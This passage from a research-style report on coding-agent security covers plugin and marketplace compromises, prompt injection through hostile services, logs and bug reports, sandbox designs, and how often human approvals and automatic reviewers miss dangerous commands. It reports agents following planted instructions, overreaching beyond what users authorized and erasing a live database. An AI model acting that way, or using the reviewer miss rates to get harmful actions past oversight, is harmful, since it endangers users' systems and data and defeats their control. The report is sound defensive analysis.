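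The fix is a short check that compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ. Anthropic added it to Claude Code in June, and AIR confirmed OpenAI's fix for Codex on August 12. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported on September 21 that Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot and that Google would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

On September 27, Digital Matters still found no sign of a fix for Copilot and no security notice from any of the four vendors. The release notes for the repaired version of Claude Code listed nine changes but didn't mention the fix, so users who rely on them to decide when to update had no reason to install it quickly.

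Buying agents from several vendors would not have helped a company if all of those vendors were among these four. The marketplaces could not fully solve the problem either. The agents themselves lacked the check, so every machine needed an updated agent.

#### The Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

The code editor Cursor has its own marketplace for extensions. On October 29, 2026, from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, it offered an altered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, according to Cursor's *Security notice*. The copy appeared under Anthropic's real identifier, so even a careful user would have had little reason to suspect it. Copies from Anthropic's official channels were unaffected.

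The altered extension tried to give the attacker lasting remote access by adding a login key to the machine. It also sent the attacker details such as the user's name and the names of stored settings. On most machines, the attacker could not have logged in because the hostile code contained errors and the extension lacked the administrator rights it needed. Cursor still advised affected users to replace all credentials accessible from those machines.

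In its first notice, Cursor reported that at most 5,000 users were affected. In a later update, quoted in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026), it wrote that at most 5,000 users "potentially received" the altered extension. Cursor has not published how many machines ran the code. The first notice listed only one altered version, but the revised notice, published in Japanese as *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, lists two, so a user who checked only for the first could have missed the problem.

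Cursor removed the extension, closed the whole marketplace, replaced its keys and rebuilt the marketplace before reopening it. The hosting company took the attacker's server offline. The extension had installed separate programs that kept running after it was uninstalled, so Cursor published tools to remove them.

The attacker had started with an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, a supplier that ran and trained models for Cursor. The key gave access to records of past agent sessions, mostly from 2025. Some of these records still contained credentials, which the attacker used to reach other Cursor systems. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.05% of users had session records exposed. Session records can therefore be as sensitive as the machines the agents worked on.

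### Why the known harm was small

The attackers' own mistakes and choices limited much of the harm. The code in the Amazon extension contained an error, and the person who altered Cline's package chose to install a legitimate program. In the Cursor case, both the attacker's errors and the normal restriction on administrator rights limited the harm, and that restriction would also hinder a more skilled attacker. The low harm in these events is therefore weak evidence that a future attack would do little damage.

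Quick detection also limited the spread. Cline's altered package averaged about 500 downloads an hour, and a week at that pace would have brought the total to about 84,000. Cursor's upper limit of 5,000 users over 11 hours works out to at most about 450 an hour. Staged updates, which a later section covers, slow the spread by offering a new version to a few machines first.

### Documentation that points to unclaimed names

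Many websites now publish documentation files for AI agents, and these files can name packages to install. In a study reported on August 30, 2026, in TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, researchers examined 6,214 active domains belonging to defense contractors, large technology companies and members of the Fortune 500, and found 8,265 such files. On 120 of the domains, or about 2%, a file pointed to at least one package or domain name that nobody had registered.

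The researchers registered some of these names and offered harmless packages that reported each installation. The first report from a Fortune 500 company arrived in less than an hour, and "a few dozen more" followed. Claude, Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes had all installed the packages. An attacker who registered the names first could have delivered malware instead.

The risk resembles that of package names that models invent, but here the name comes from a company's own documentation, so an agent that carefully follows the official instructions would still install the package. Possible causes include typing errors, abandoned packages and documentation that a model wrote. The company can remove the danger by correcting the file or registering the name itself.

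The experiment shows that agents do install such packages inside large companies, but not how often, because nobody counted the agents that read the files and installed nothing.

### One hostile service and ten agents

Developers often work on separate parts of the same product, and their agents exchange data with shared services. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker controls one of those services. The attacker has no access to the other developers' machines, but can put instructions in the service's replies to their agents.

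In one experiment, ten independent agents shared a single hostile service, which affected 85% to 99% of them on average, depending on the model. The experiment used ten different inputs, so these averages do not show how far any single input would spread.

Fu and colleagues also ran 3,000 trials with five models, using versions of the same application in four programming languages. They tried to waste computing resources, expose information or make unauthorized changes to a project, and succeeded in 2,845 trials (94.8%). One kind of attack kept agents repeating their work until they had used more than 2,000 times as much text as the normal task required, which would greatly increase a customer's bill.

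These trials used a simple research harness. The attacks succeeded less often on commercial products, but they still worked in 61.3% of trials on Codex and 58.7% on Claude Code. Both products blocked several attacks that openly requested a sensitive operation, but they blocked attacks less reliably when the harmful action resembled routine maintenance.

The trials took place in a controlled application with a service that was hostile from the start. They show how agents respond once an attacker controls something the agents depend on, but do not measure how often attackers gain such control.

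Fu and colleagues showed in a controlled test that a hijacked agent could write hostile instructions into new project material, which then influenced a newly started agent.

### How often agents follow planted instructions

Measured resistance to prompt injection depends heavily on the test. Fu and colleagues gave two models the same hostile text in three places and made sure the model received it each time. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

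| Where the model met the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| An existing file used for debugging | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log from the running program | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| A reply to the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted this text about 98% of the time in the first case and about 2% of the time in the last, so a vendor that tested only the first case would overestimate the model's resistance. Agents need to act on error messages to do their work, which may make a model more likely to follow an instruction in one. Neither model was among the strongest available in late 2026, and the experiment covered only three kinds of harmful action.

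Other recent results also vary widely. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt incidents that others had already reported, planted instructions worked far less often than in the last row of the table. Vendors may have had time to train against those attacks.

The security company Tenet reported an 85% success rate with planted bug reports in controlled tests of Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Tenet also counted 2,388 organizations exposed to this attack. Like AIR's figure for the plugin flaw, this count measures possible reach.

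Even if each agent rarely follows an attacker's text, at least one is likely to when many agents read it. If each of 100 agents independently has a 2.2% chance of following the text, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.978¹⁰⁰, or about 89%. Agents that run the same model are not fully independent, so the actual chance could be lower. But the attacker may need only one agent to follow the text, if that agent holds the credentials for publishing an update.

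Vendors can block some attack routes without making the model itself more resistant to attack. At a security conference in August 2026, researchers showed that a single malicious GitHub issue could hijack automated agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All three companies released mitigations, but eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) warned that organizations with similar default settings could still be at risk.

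Sometimes the danger is in the software around the model. In June 2026, Amazon disclosed that its coding plugins could automatically run commands from a hostile project's configuration files when a user opened the project. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), the user first had to confirm that they trusted the project. Even a model that always recognized planted instructions could not have prevented this, because the plugin ran the commands without involving the model.

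When Fu and colleagues added a general security warning to the model's prompt, most attacks still succeeded. Explicit rules against particular operations stopped many more attacks but also made agents refuse legitimate work. The researchers suggest that software outside the model should check sensitive actions before they run, taking into account which service prompted them. For example, a service that reports an error in its own data would have no authority to change permissions on a developer's laptop.

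## How does a sandbox confine what a model runs?

A sandbox limits which files an agent can change, which addresses it can contact and which accounts it can use. An agent needs this access to do damage, whether it is mistaken or hijacked. The limits are enforced outside the model, so they still work when an attacker has misled it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a security design for agents that manage servers, assumes that an attacker already controls the agent and requires every safeguard to hold anyway.

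In a routine task, a user asks an agent to add a package to a JavaScript project and run the project's tests. The agent issues two commands. The first downloads the package from the npm registry and may also run a set-up script that came with it. The second starts the tests, which run the project's code together with the package's. The user may have read none of this code.

### Files

The install needs to write to the project folder, and the tests need to read that folder and write some temporary files. Neither needs access to the user's photos or SSH keys.

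When a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, shell commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. If the package's script tries to delete the user's documents, the operating system blocks the deletion. But by default, according to Anthropic, sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the user blocks access. Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock to block access to the rest of the home folder by default. They report that Python, Node and other common tools ran unmodified in it once they gave each tool access to its temporary folders.

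Some files inside the project also need protection, because other programs act on them later. Git, for example, can run a script from the project's Git folder whenever the user saves a version. If a sandboxed command could edit this script, it could get its own code to run outside the sandbox. Claude Code and Cursor therefore block changes to such scripts and to settings that control the agent. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex makes the whole Git folder read-only. This also protects saved versions from mistaken deletion, but work that the user has not yet saved in Git remains at risk.

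### System calls

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a request, called a *system call*, to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. A sandbox that enforces its rules on system calls can block actions that the agent's text doesn't reveal. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives the example of a tool described as checking a code change. The tool does check it, but also deletes a system file that stores password data. The agent's request and the tool's reply both look normal, and only the system call shows the deletion.

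Sandlock divides the decisions between the kernel and a supervisor program outside the sandbox. The kernel enforces rules that are fixed in advance, such as which folders a command may write to. The supervisor handles requests whose details matter, such as the address a command tries to contact. A hostile program could try to change those details between the check and the action, so the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and opens the connection itself.

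In the example task, the install needs network access but the tests may not need it, so a single fixed set of rules would be either too strict for the install or too loose for the tests. Sandlock lets the harness detect when the test program starts and cut off its network access for the rest of the run.

Joos and Pradel also criticize fixed rules. Their system uses a language model to judge unfamiliar system calls by how safe they are and whether the task needs them. It reduced the success rate of 340 attacks on a coding agent from 99.4% to 10.6%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, but each took an average of 47 seconds longer. Since about one attack in ten still succeeded, such a judge is better used to supplement a fixed boundary than to replace it.

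### Network addresses

*Egress* is network traffic that leaves an execution environment. If a sandbox limits file access but not egress, a hostile package can send out whatever it can read. Anthropic warns that a command may be able to regain network access by changing the system if the sandbox limits only egress.

In Claude Code's sandbox, a command can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program that runs on the user's machine outside the sandbox and checks each hostname against a list of allowed ones. The list starts empty, so at the first install someone has to decide whether to allow the npm registry. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar policy that the company uses for its own staff. It allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

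A rule that allows a hostname covers everything stored behind it. Anthropic warns that allowing github.com can create a path for stolen data, presumably because anyone can open an account there. Anthropic's proxy also relies on the hostname that the program supplies and doesn't normally decrypt the traffic, so hostile code may sometimes reach a host that isn't on the list. Sandlock can apply finer rules, such as letting a command fetch data from a site but not send any. For encrypted sites, this works only if the user lets the sandbox decrypt the traffic.

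Most database drivers, the components that connect a program to its database, ignore the proxy settings, so they cannot connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox, even to an allowed host. Anthropic suggests that scripts needing a database run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access and a request for approval each time. Tests that can alter a database would then run without a boundary, and in Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of the Replit incident, such tests erased the live records.

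### Credentials

Installing a public package requires no credentials, but a developer's machine usually stores several, in files and in settings that every new program inherits. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so the user must name each one. The user can either block a credential or *mask* it. A command receives only a placeholder for a masked credential, and the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value in requests to approved hosts.

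A hostile package that copies the placeholder gains nothing it can use elsewhere. But while the package runs, it can send requests to an approved host, and the proxy will add the real credential to them. Masking therefore protects against theft of the credential more than against its misuse. It also requires the proxy to decrypt traffic, a feature that Anthropic calls experimental.

Other products also keep credentials outside the sandbox. Sandboxes from the software company Docker can pass an agent's sign-in through a proxy on the host, which stores the credentials. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* describes cloud sessions in which a proxy holds the user's GitHub token and gives the sandbox a narrower credential for the repository.

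The cloud version of Codex separates the two steps of the example. It installs the packages in a setup phase, with access to the network and any secrets the user has configured. It then removes the secrets and runs the agent offline, unless the user has enabled internet access. Malicious package code that runs during the tests would therefore have no access to the secrets or, by default, the internet, but a malicious set-up script would have access to both because it runs in the first phase.

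Podala Narasimha recommends using credentials that expire quickly and work with only one service, and keeping all credentials out of sandboxes that run generated code. Someone who steals a token that expires after an hour can't use it the next day, but could still delete a database before it expires.

A sandbox does not stop the company that runs the model from receiving what the agent reads. Anthropic points out that if the agent opens a file that contains a password, the harness sends the text to that company, whether or not the agent's commands run in a sandbox.

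### What remains afterwards

The simplest way to undo a task's side effects is to discard the machine it ran on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the most common method, which is to start a new container from a known image (a stored copy of a prepared system) and destroy the container when the task ends. All changes made inside the container disappear, except for the exported work. Podala Narasimha wants a separate sandbox for each session, because a sandbox shared by several users could carry harmful material from one session to the next.

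On a laptop the user normally wants to keep the result, so the project folder remains, with the new package in it. Docker's sandboxes run the agent in a microVM, but according to Docker's *Default security posture*, the agent works directly on the user's project folder by default, and changes appear there at once. If the user later starts the application in an ordinary terminal, the package's code runs outside the sandbox with the user's full rights.

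A sandbox can also hold changes for review before applying them. Sandlock can record a command's writes in a separate layer and leave the original files untouched. When the command ends, the user or the harness can inspect the changes, then merge or discard them.

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) tested a related idea from databases, in which a command either completes or leaves the files as they were. The prototype runs harmless commands directly and blocks a list of destructive ones. Before running any other command, it copies the whole project. It restores the copy if the command ends with an error and deletes the copy otherwise.

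The prototype handled all 80 attempts correctly, 20 in each of four categories: harmless commands, destructive commands, changes that failed and changes that succeeded. The test was small, with ten scenarios, one project of about 250 megabytes and a model with about 26 million parameters. Even if the attempts were independent, 20 successes out of 20 in a category would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

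Yan reports that the sandbox adds 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds, to each command, but the paper's timings imply a higher percentage. Installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, 39% longer. Most of the extra time went into copying the project. At the same speed, copying a 10-gigabyte project would add more than a minute to every command that changes something. Storage that records only the changed parts should be much faster, and Yan mentions it as a possible improvement.

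A more serious weakness is that the prototype restores files only after an error. A command that deletes the wrong folder usually finishes without an error. Unless the command is on the blocked list, the prototype treats the deletion as a success and discards the copy that could have reversed it. Keeping the copies for a few days would let users undo such mistakes but would take more storage.

File rollback also can't reverse anything that happened on another machine. Yan proposes that the sandbox instead take an opposite action, such as shutting down a cloud server that the agent started. This requires a known opposite for every permitted action, and some actions, such as sending an email, have none.

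### Kinds of isolation

Several technologies can enforce these limits. They differ mainly in how much the confined program shares with the *host*, the machine it runs on.

*Operating-system rules* share the most with the host. The agent's command runs as an ordinary program on the host's kernel, which blocks actions the rules don't allow. Macs have a built-in system for this called Seatbelt. On Linux, Landlock restricts access to files and network ports, seccomp blocks chosen system calls, and bubblewrap gives a program its own restricted view of the files and network. Codex uses Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux. These rules need no separate copy of the operating system, so a sandboxed command starts quickly. Wang and Zheng found that Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to start-up and caused no measurable loss of speed on a database server.

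A *container* has its own set of files, processes and network connections but still uses the host's kernel. As *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes, all containers on a machine therefore share any flaw in that kernel. In Wang and Zheng's test, a trivial command took roughly a quarter of a second in a Docker container, about 44 times as long as in Sandlock. The database server reached about 76% of its normal throughput.

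Google's *gVisor* adds a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program between the container and the host. It handles most system calls itself, so the container has fewer ways to reach a flaw in the host's kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that in one healthcare company's system, opening a network connection took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer with gVisor, and reading files in sequence took 20% to 40% longer. Neither delay mattered much there, because the agents spent most of their time waiting for the model. Software builds that read thousands of files could slow down more noticeably.

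Attackers who take over the kernel inside a *microVM* would still need a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the host. Amazon's Firecracker simulates only a few devices, so it has less code that could contain a flaw. *Tracekit Box* runs each job in its own Firecracker microVM and reports start-up times in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Kata Containers wraps each container in a light virtual machine. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates Kata's isolation above gVisor's, because gVisor leaves some system calls to the host, but rates Kata as slower than an ordinary Docker container.

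*Language runtimes* confine code within a program. Code compiled to the WebAssembly format can use only its own memory and the functions that the runtime provides. If the runtime provides no function for opening files, the code can't open any. This works well for short calculations that a model writes, but ordinary package installers and test suites would often need adapting first because they are written for a complete operating system. The runtime runs on the host's kernel, so a flaw in the runtime could expose the host.

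| Kind | Boundary | Overhead | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | Checks in the host's kernel | About 5 ms per start for Sandlock | The host's kernel and all permitted files |
| Container | Separate files, processes and network | About 0.26 s per start; 24% less database throughput | The host's kernel and any shared folders |
| gVisor | A second kernel that runs as a program | 2–5 ms per connection; 20–40% on sequential file reads | gVisor itself and the system calls it passes on |
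| MicroVM | A separate kernel on simulated hardware | Roughly 0.1–0.3 s per start for Firecracker; no figure for Kata | The virtual machine software and any shared folders |
| WebAssembly | A runtime inside a program | No comparable figure | The runtime and the functions it offers |

The overheads come from different machines and tasks, and the Firecracker range is approximate. How often a sandbox starts matters more than some of the differences between rows. If an agent runs 50 commands and each starts a new container, start-up takes about 13 seconds in total. Starting Sandlock 50 times takes a quarter of a second. A microVM that starts once and serves the whole session adds only a fraction of a second.

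The table doesn't rank the five kinds by strength. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but doesn't rank Seatbelt against them, because its relative strength depends on the attack. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM when mutually hostile users share a machine. A later section covers how often each boundary has failed.

### What three coding agents enforce by default

Fewer than 40% of the agent users in Prasakis's survey ran their agents in a sandbox, so for many people the default settings probably determine how much confinement they get. The table gives the defaults for agents that run on the user's own machine. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes the settings for Cursor's agent.

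| | Codex | Claude Code | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | On | Off | On in the recommended mode, for shell commands that can work inside it |
| Where commands can write | The project and temporary folders | Wherever the user can; with the sandbox on, mainly the project and a temporary folder | The project and temporary folders |
| Network | Off | Open; with the sandbox on, no host until something approves it | Open to a built-in list of package registries and developer sites |
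| The example's install command | Codex asks the user before running it | A second AI model normally reviews it, and it then runs with the user's rights | It can run in the sandbox without a prompt |

The three companies balance convenience and safety differently. Codex interrupts the user for a routine download. Cursor avoids this by allowing the npm registry in advance, but its list of allowed domains also includes github.com, a broad domain of the kind Anthropic warns about. Cursor's sandboxed commands can also read files outside the project by default. On October 1, 2026, Cursor added a setting that makes the agent ask before reading them.

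Claude Code relies mainly on review before a command runs. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of the source code of eleven coding agents, classes Claude Code's sandbox as optional. When the user turns the sandbox on, it covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and add-on servers that run on the user's machine keep the user's full access. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that a sandbox gives incomplete protection if the agent can reach a helper tool outside it. Running the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine closes this gap.

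Some agents also keep running when their sandbox fails. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, perhaps because a required program is missing, commands run without it unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. On Windows, commands run unconfined unless the user works inside Microsoft's Linux subsystem. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude Code and Cursor can both propose running it again outside the sandbox. In Claude Code's automatic mode and Cursor's recommended mode, an AI model decides whether to allow this.

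Users therefore can't tell much about what a product blocks from the word "sandbox" in its settings. GitHub Copilot's sandbox, which GitHub (2026) released as a public preview in June, can restrict both file access and network traffic. But according to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, turning it on doesn't block outgoing connections. A hostile package could still send the project's source code to any address, although it could not delete files outside the folders it may write to. Users can block outgoing traffic separately.

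### Harm through permitted access

A sandbox can't prevent damage that an agent does with access the user has deliberately granted. Suppose the project's tests need a company database, so the user allows the database's address and provides a valid password. The sandbox can restrict the connection to that database, but it can't determine whether a command sent over the connection should read a customer's record or delete the whole table.

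The Replit reconstruction posed the same problem. A sandbox that blocked the connection to the live database would have saved the records, but it would also have stopped the agent from running the tests. Replit later gave development work its own database, which avoids having to choose between protecting the records and running the tests.

Other permissions carry the same risk. An agent allowed to edit a project may also be able to delete it, and one that can push code to a repository may start an automatic release. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* notes that access to an allowed service can permit changes and deployments as well as reading, and advises users to choose credentials with only the permissions the task requires. If the agent only has to analyze sales figures, for example, a read-only database account prevents it from changing the records even if the model makes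 a mistake or follows planted instructions.

Splitting a task can also limit what any one step can do. With Sandlock, a developer can let one step read private data without network access and let another use the network without seeing that data. A hijacked step then lacks either the data or the network access it needs to leak a secret. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that the first step can still pass misleading material to the second, and that the developer has to find a division that leaves each step able to do its job.

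Services can enforce some limits that a sandbox can't. Podala Narasimha's example is Kubernetes, a system that runs a company's containers across many servers. Its ordinary permissions can allow or forbid an agent to change how many copies of a program are running, but they can't make an exception for zero copies, which would take the program offline. An additional rule on the Kubernetes server can reject an agent's request for zero copies. The rule still applies if an attacker steals the agent's token and bypasses the harness.

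However, someone has to anticipate each harmful request. The rule in Podala Narasimha's example accepts any number of copies above zero, so an agent could reduce a busy service from 100 copies to one, which might make it nearly as unavailable as if it were shut down.

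## Do approval prompts and automatic reviewers catch harmful commands?

A sandbox doesn't block harmful commands that use only the access it permits, so a person or a second AI model has to catch them before they run. Users of coding agents choose among four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who decides | In Claude Code | In Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | The user, in an approval prompt | Manual mode | The default mode, which asks only when an action would leave the sandbox |
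| Approve by rule | A rule the user wrote earlier | Allow, ask and deny rules | Rules that match the start of a command |
| Automatic review | A second AI model | Auto mode | Auto-review |
| No checks | Nobody, in almost all cases | Bypass permissions mode | Full Access mode |

Rules suit commands that are always safe or never acceptable. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a rule that forbids a command applies in every mode, even when the other checks are off. An instruction in the conversation, such as "don't push", is less dependable. Auto mode's reviewer treats it as a reason to block, but both the reviewer and the agent can lose the instruction when Claude Code condenses the history.

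Automatic review interrupts users far less often than manual approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 requests.

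On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans, though users who had already chosen another default could keep it. Auto mode has since become the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Unattended runs start in manual mode unless the developer chooses otherwise, and in manual mode these runs don't carry out any action that needs approval and hasn't received it, because Claude Code refuses it.

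### Approval rates and fatigue

In its announcement of the new default, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In March the figure was 93%. Most commands are safe and a careful person would approve them too, so such rates don't prove that users are careless. OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual actions, which is a better sign of inattention, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

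Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic's figures from around June 2026 show that 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode without checks, and 62% of users had used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. Almost half of command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Five percent allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, but Anthropic does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Allowing an interpreter is nearly as broad as allowing every command, because the agent can write any program and run it. Auto mode therefore ignores these rules while it is on.

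Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file contained a permanent approval for a command that starts another copy of Codex without checks.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. A prompt usually shows the command but not its effect on the user's files, so a request to run a set-up script looks routine whatever the script contains.

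*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely to do this (61%) as the rest (67%), and the difference is small enough to be chance.

Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice were more likely to say they often approved something without close review (70%, compared with 43% of the others). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This result doesn't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless, and all the answers are self-reports from a non-random sample.

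Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. A product that learned from such approvals could turn a tired user's decisions into permanent rules.

### The study with 1,053 testers

Anthropic compared how people and auto mode responded to the same dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behavior the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer.

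The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, which is enough to complete the table.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Asking these testers to check the 116 commands that auto mode allowed would have added little protection. They caught only 6 of them, so the two checks together would have blocked 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

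The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Fatigue is a plausible explanation for the decline, but if the vendor did not randomize when the dangerous command appeared, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

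The testers were not working on their own code, and a bad approval had no consequences for them. Someone whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating their work, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also gives no figure from this study for harmless commands that auto mode would have blocked, which matters because a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%.

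People did much better in another experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, some of which went beyond what the user had authorized. Participants who decided on each action approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones and stopped about 60%. The short session probably caused less fatigue, and the actions differed from those in Anthropic's study. The gap between 60% and 13.6% shows that the measured human catch rate depends heavily on the test.

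Rules written in advance blocked less overreach than decisions made on each action. Among the first 94 participants analyzed, the difference was 25 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 10 to 40 points). The interval is wide because only 16 of those participants had written rules.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the problem of artificial tasks, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and the rates for all sessions could differ if the safety systems flagged a different share in each mode.

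### How often the reviewer is wrong

Auto mode's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and removes the output because it may contain planted instructions. A quick check errs toward blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the quick check flagged.

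In Anthropic's tests of March 2026, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. The full system, which adds a slower check, blocked only 0.4%, but it missed 17% of 52 risky actions from real sessions, compared with 6.6% for the quick check alone. With only 52 actions, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on harder cases. The researchers wrote 128 requests for four administration tasks, such as canceling old computing jobs or restarting services. The requests varied in how clearly they named the target, how many items they could cover and how much damage a mistake could do. For each request, the researchers decided in advance which items the agent was allowed to change. They then checked the 253 changes the agent attempted.

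Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe changes, or 81%. Some got through because auto mode, by design, doesn't send every kind of action to the reviewer. The reviewer missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it checked and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no checks.

| Test of an automatic reviewer | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
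|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026: 52 risky actions from real sessions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, March 2026: 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out data | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026: ambiguous tasks, all actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026: ambiguous tasks, reviewed actions only | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026: synthetic cases of an agent exceeding its task, OpenAI's reviewer | 9.7% | Not measured on these cases |
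| Anthropic, August 2026: clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |

The 17% and the 81% are compatible because the two tests used different kinds of cases. Anthropic collected cases in which an agent had overstepped in ordinary work. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the reviewer had to work out exactly what the user had authorized. Anthropic's reviewer also had trouble judging what the user had authorized. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

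Ji and colleagues ran each request once, with one model and simulated tools, and Anthropic has changed the reviewer since. In a later two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer with synthetic attacks and recommended improvements. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Nobody has published a repeat of the ambiguous tasks with the newer version, so it is unclear how much the 81% figure would change.

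Results for prompt injection look much better. Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the checks off, so the test is a weak measure of what the reviewer adds. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

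If the 72 scenarios are counted as the trials, the success rate could still be as high as about 4% by the rule of three. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results.

### Ten thousand dangerous commands

If agents on many machines attempted 10,000 dangerous commands like those in Anthropic's August study, an automatic reviewer with an 11% miss rate would let about 1,100 run. People who approved them as often as the testers did would let about 8,640 run. If the commands were as ambiguous as those in the test by Ji and colleagues, the reviewer would let about 7,000 run, even if it checked every one.

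These figures assume that the number of attempts stays the same. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Users may respond by giving agents more work, which would also increase the number of dangerous commands. At the rates in Anthropic's study, auto mode would lose its advantage over the testers if agents attempted 7.8 times as many dangerous commands. It would lose its advantage over the more careful people in the simulated day, who approved 40.3%, at about 3.7 times as many, if the reviewer's miss rate were the same on those actions.

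Mistaken refusals can also far outnumber correct ones. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous (an invented rate), the 10,000 dangerous commands would come with about 100 million harmless actions. Blocking 0.4% of those would produce 400,000 mistaken refusals, compared with about 8,900 correct ones. A person asked to check every refusal would see mostly false alarms and might start approving the blocked commands by habit. Auto mode avoids this by first returning a refusal to the agent, which can look for a safer way, and involving the user after repeated refusals.

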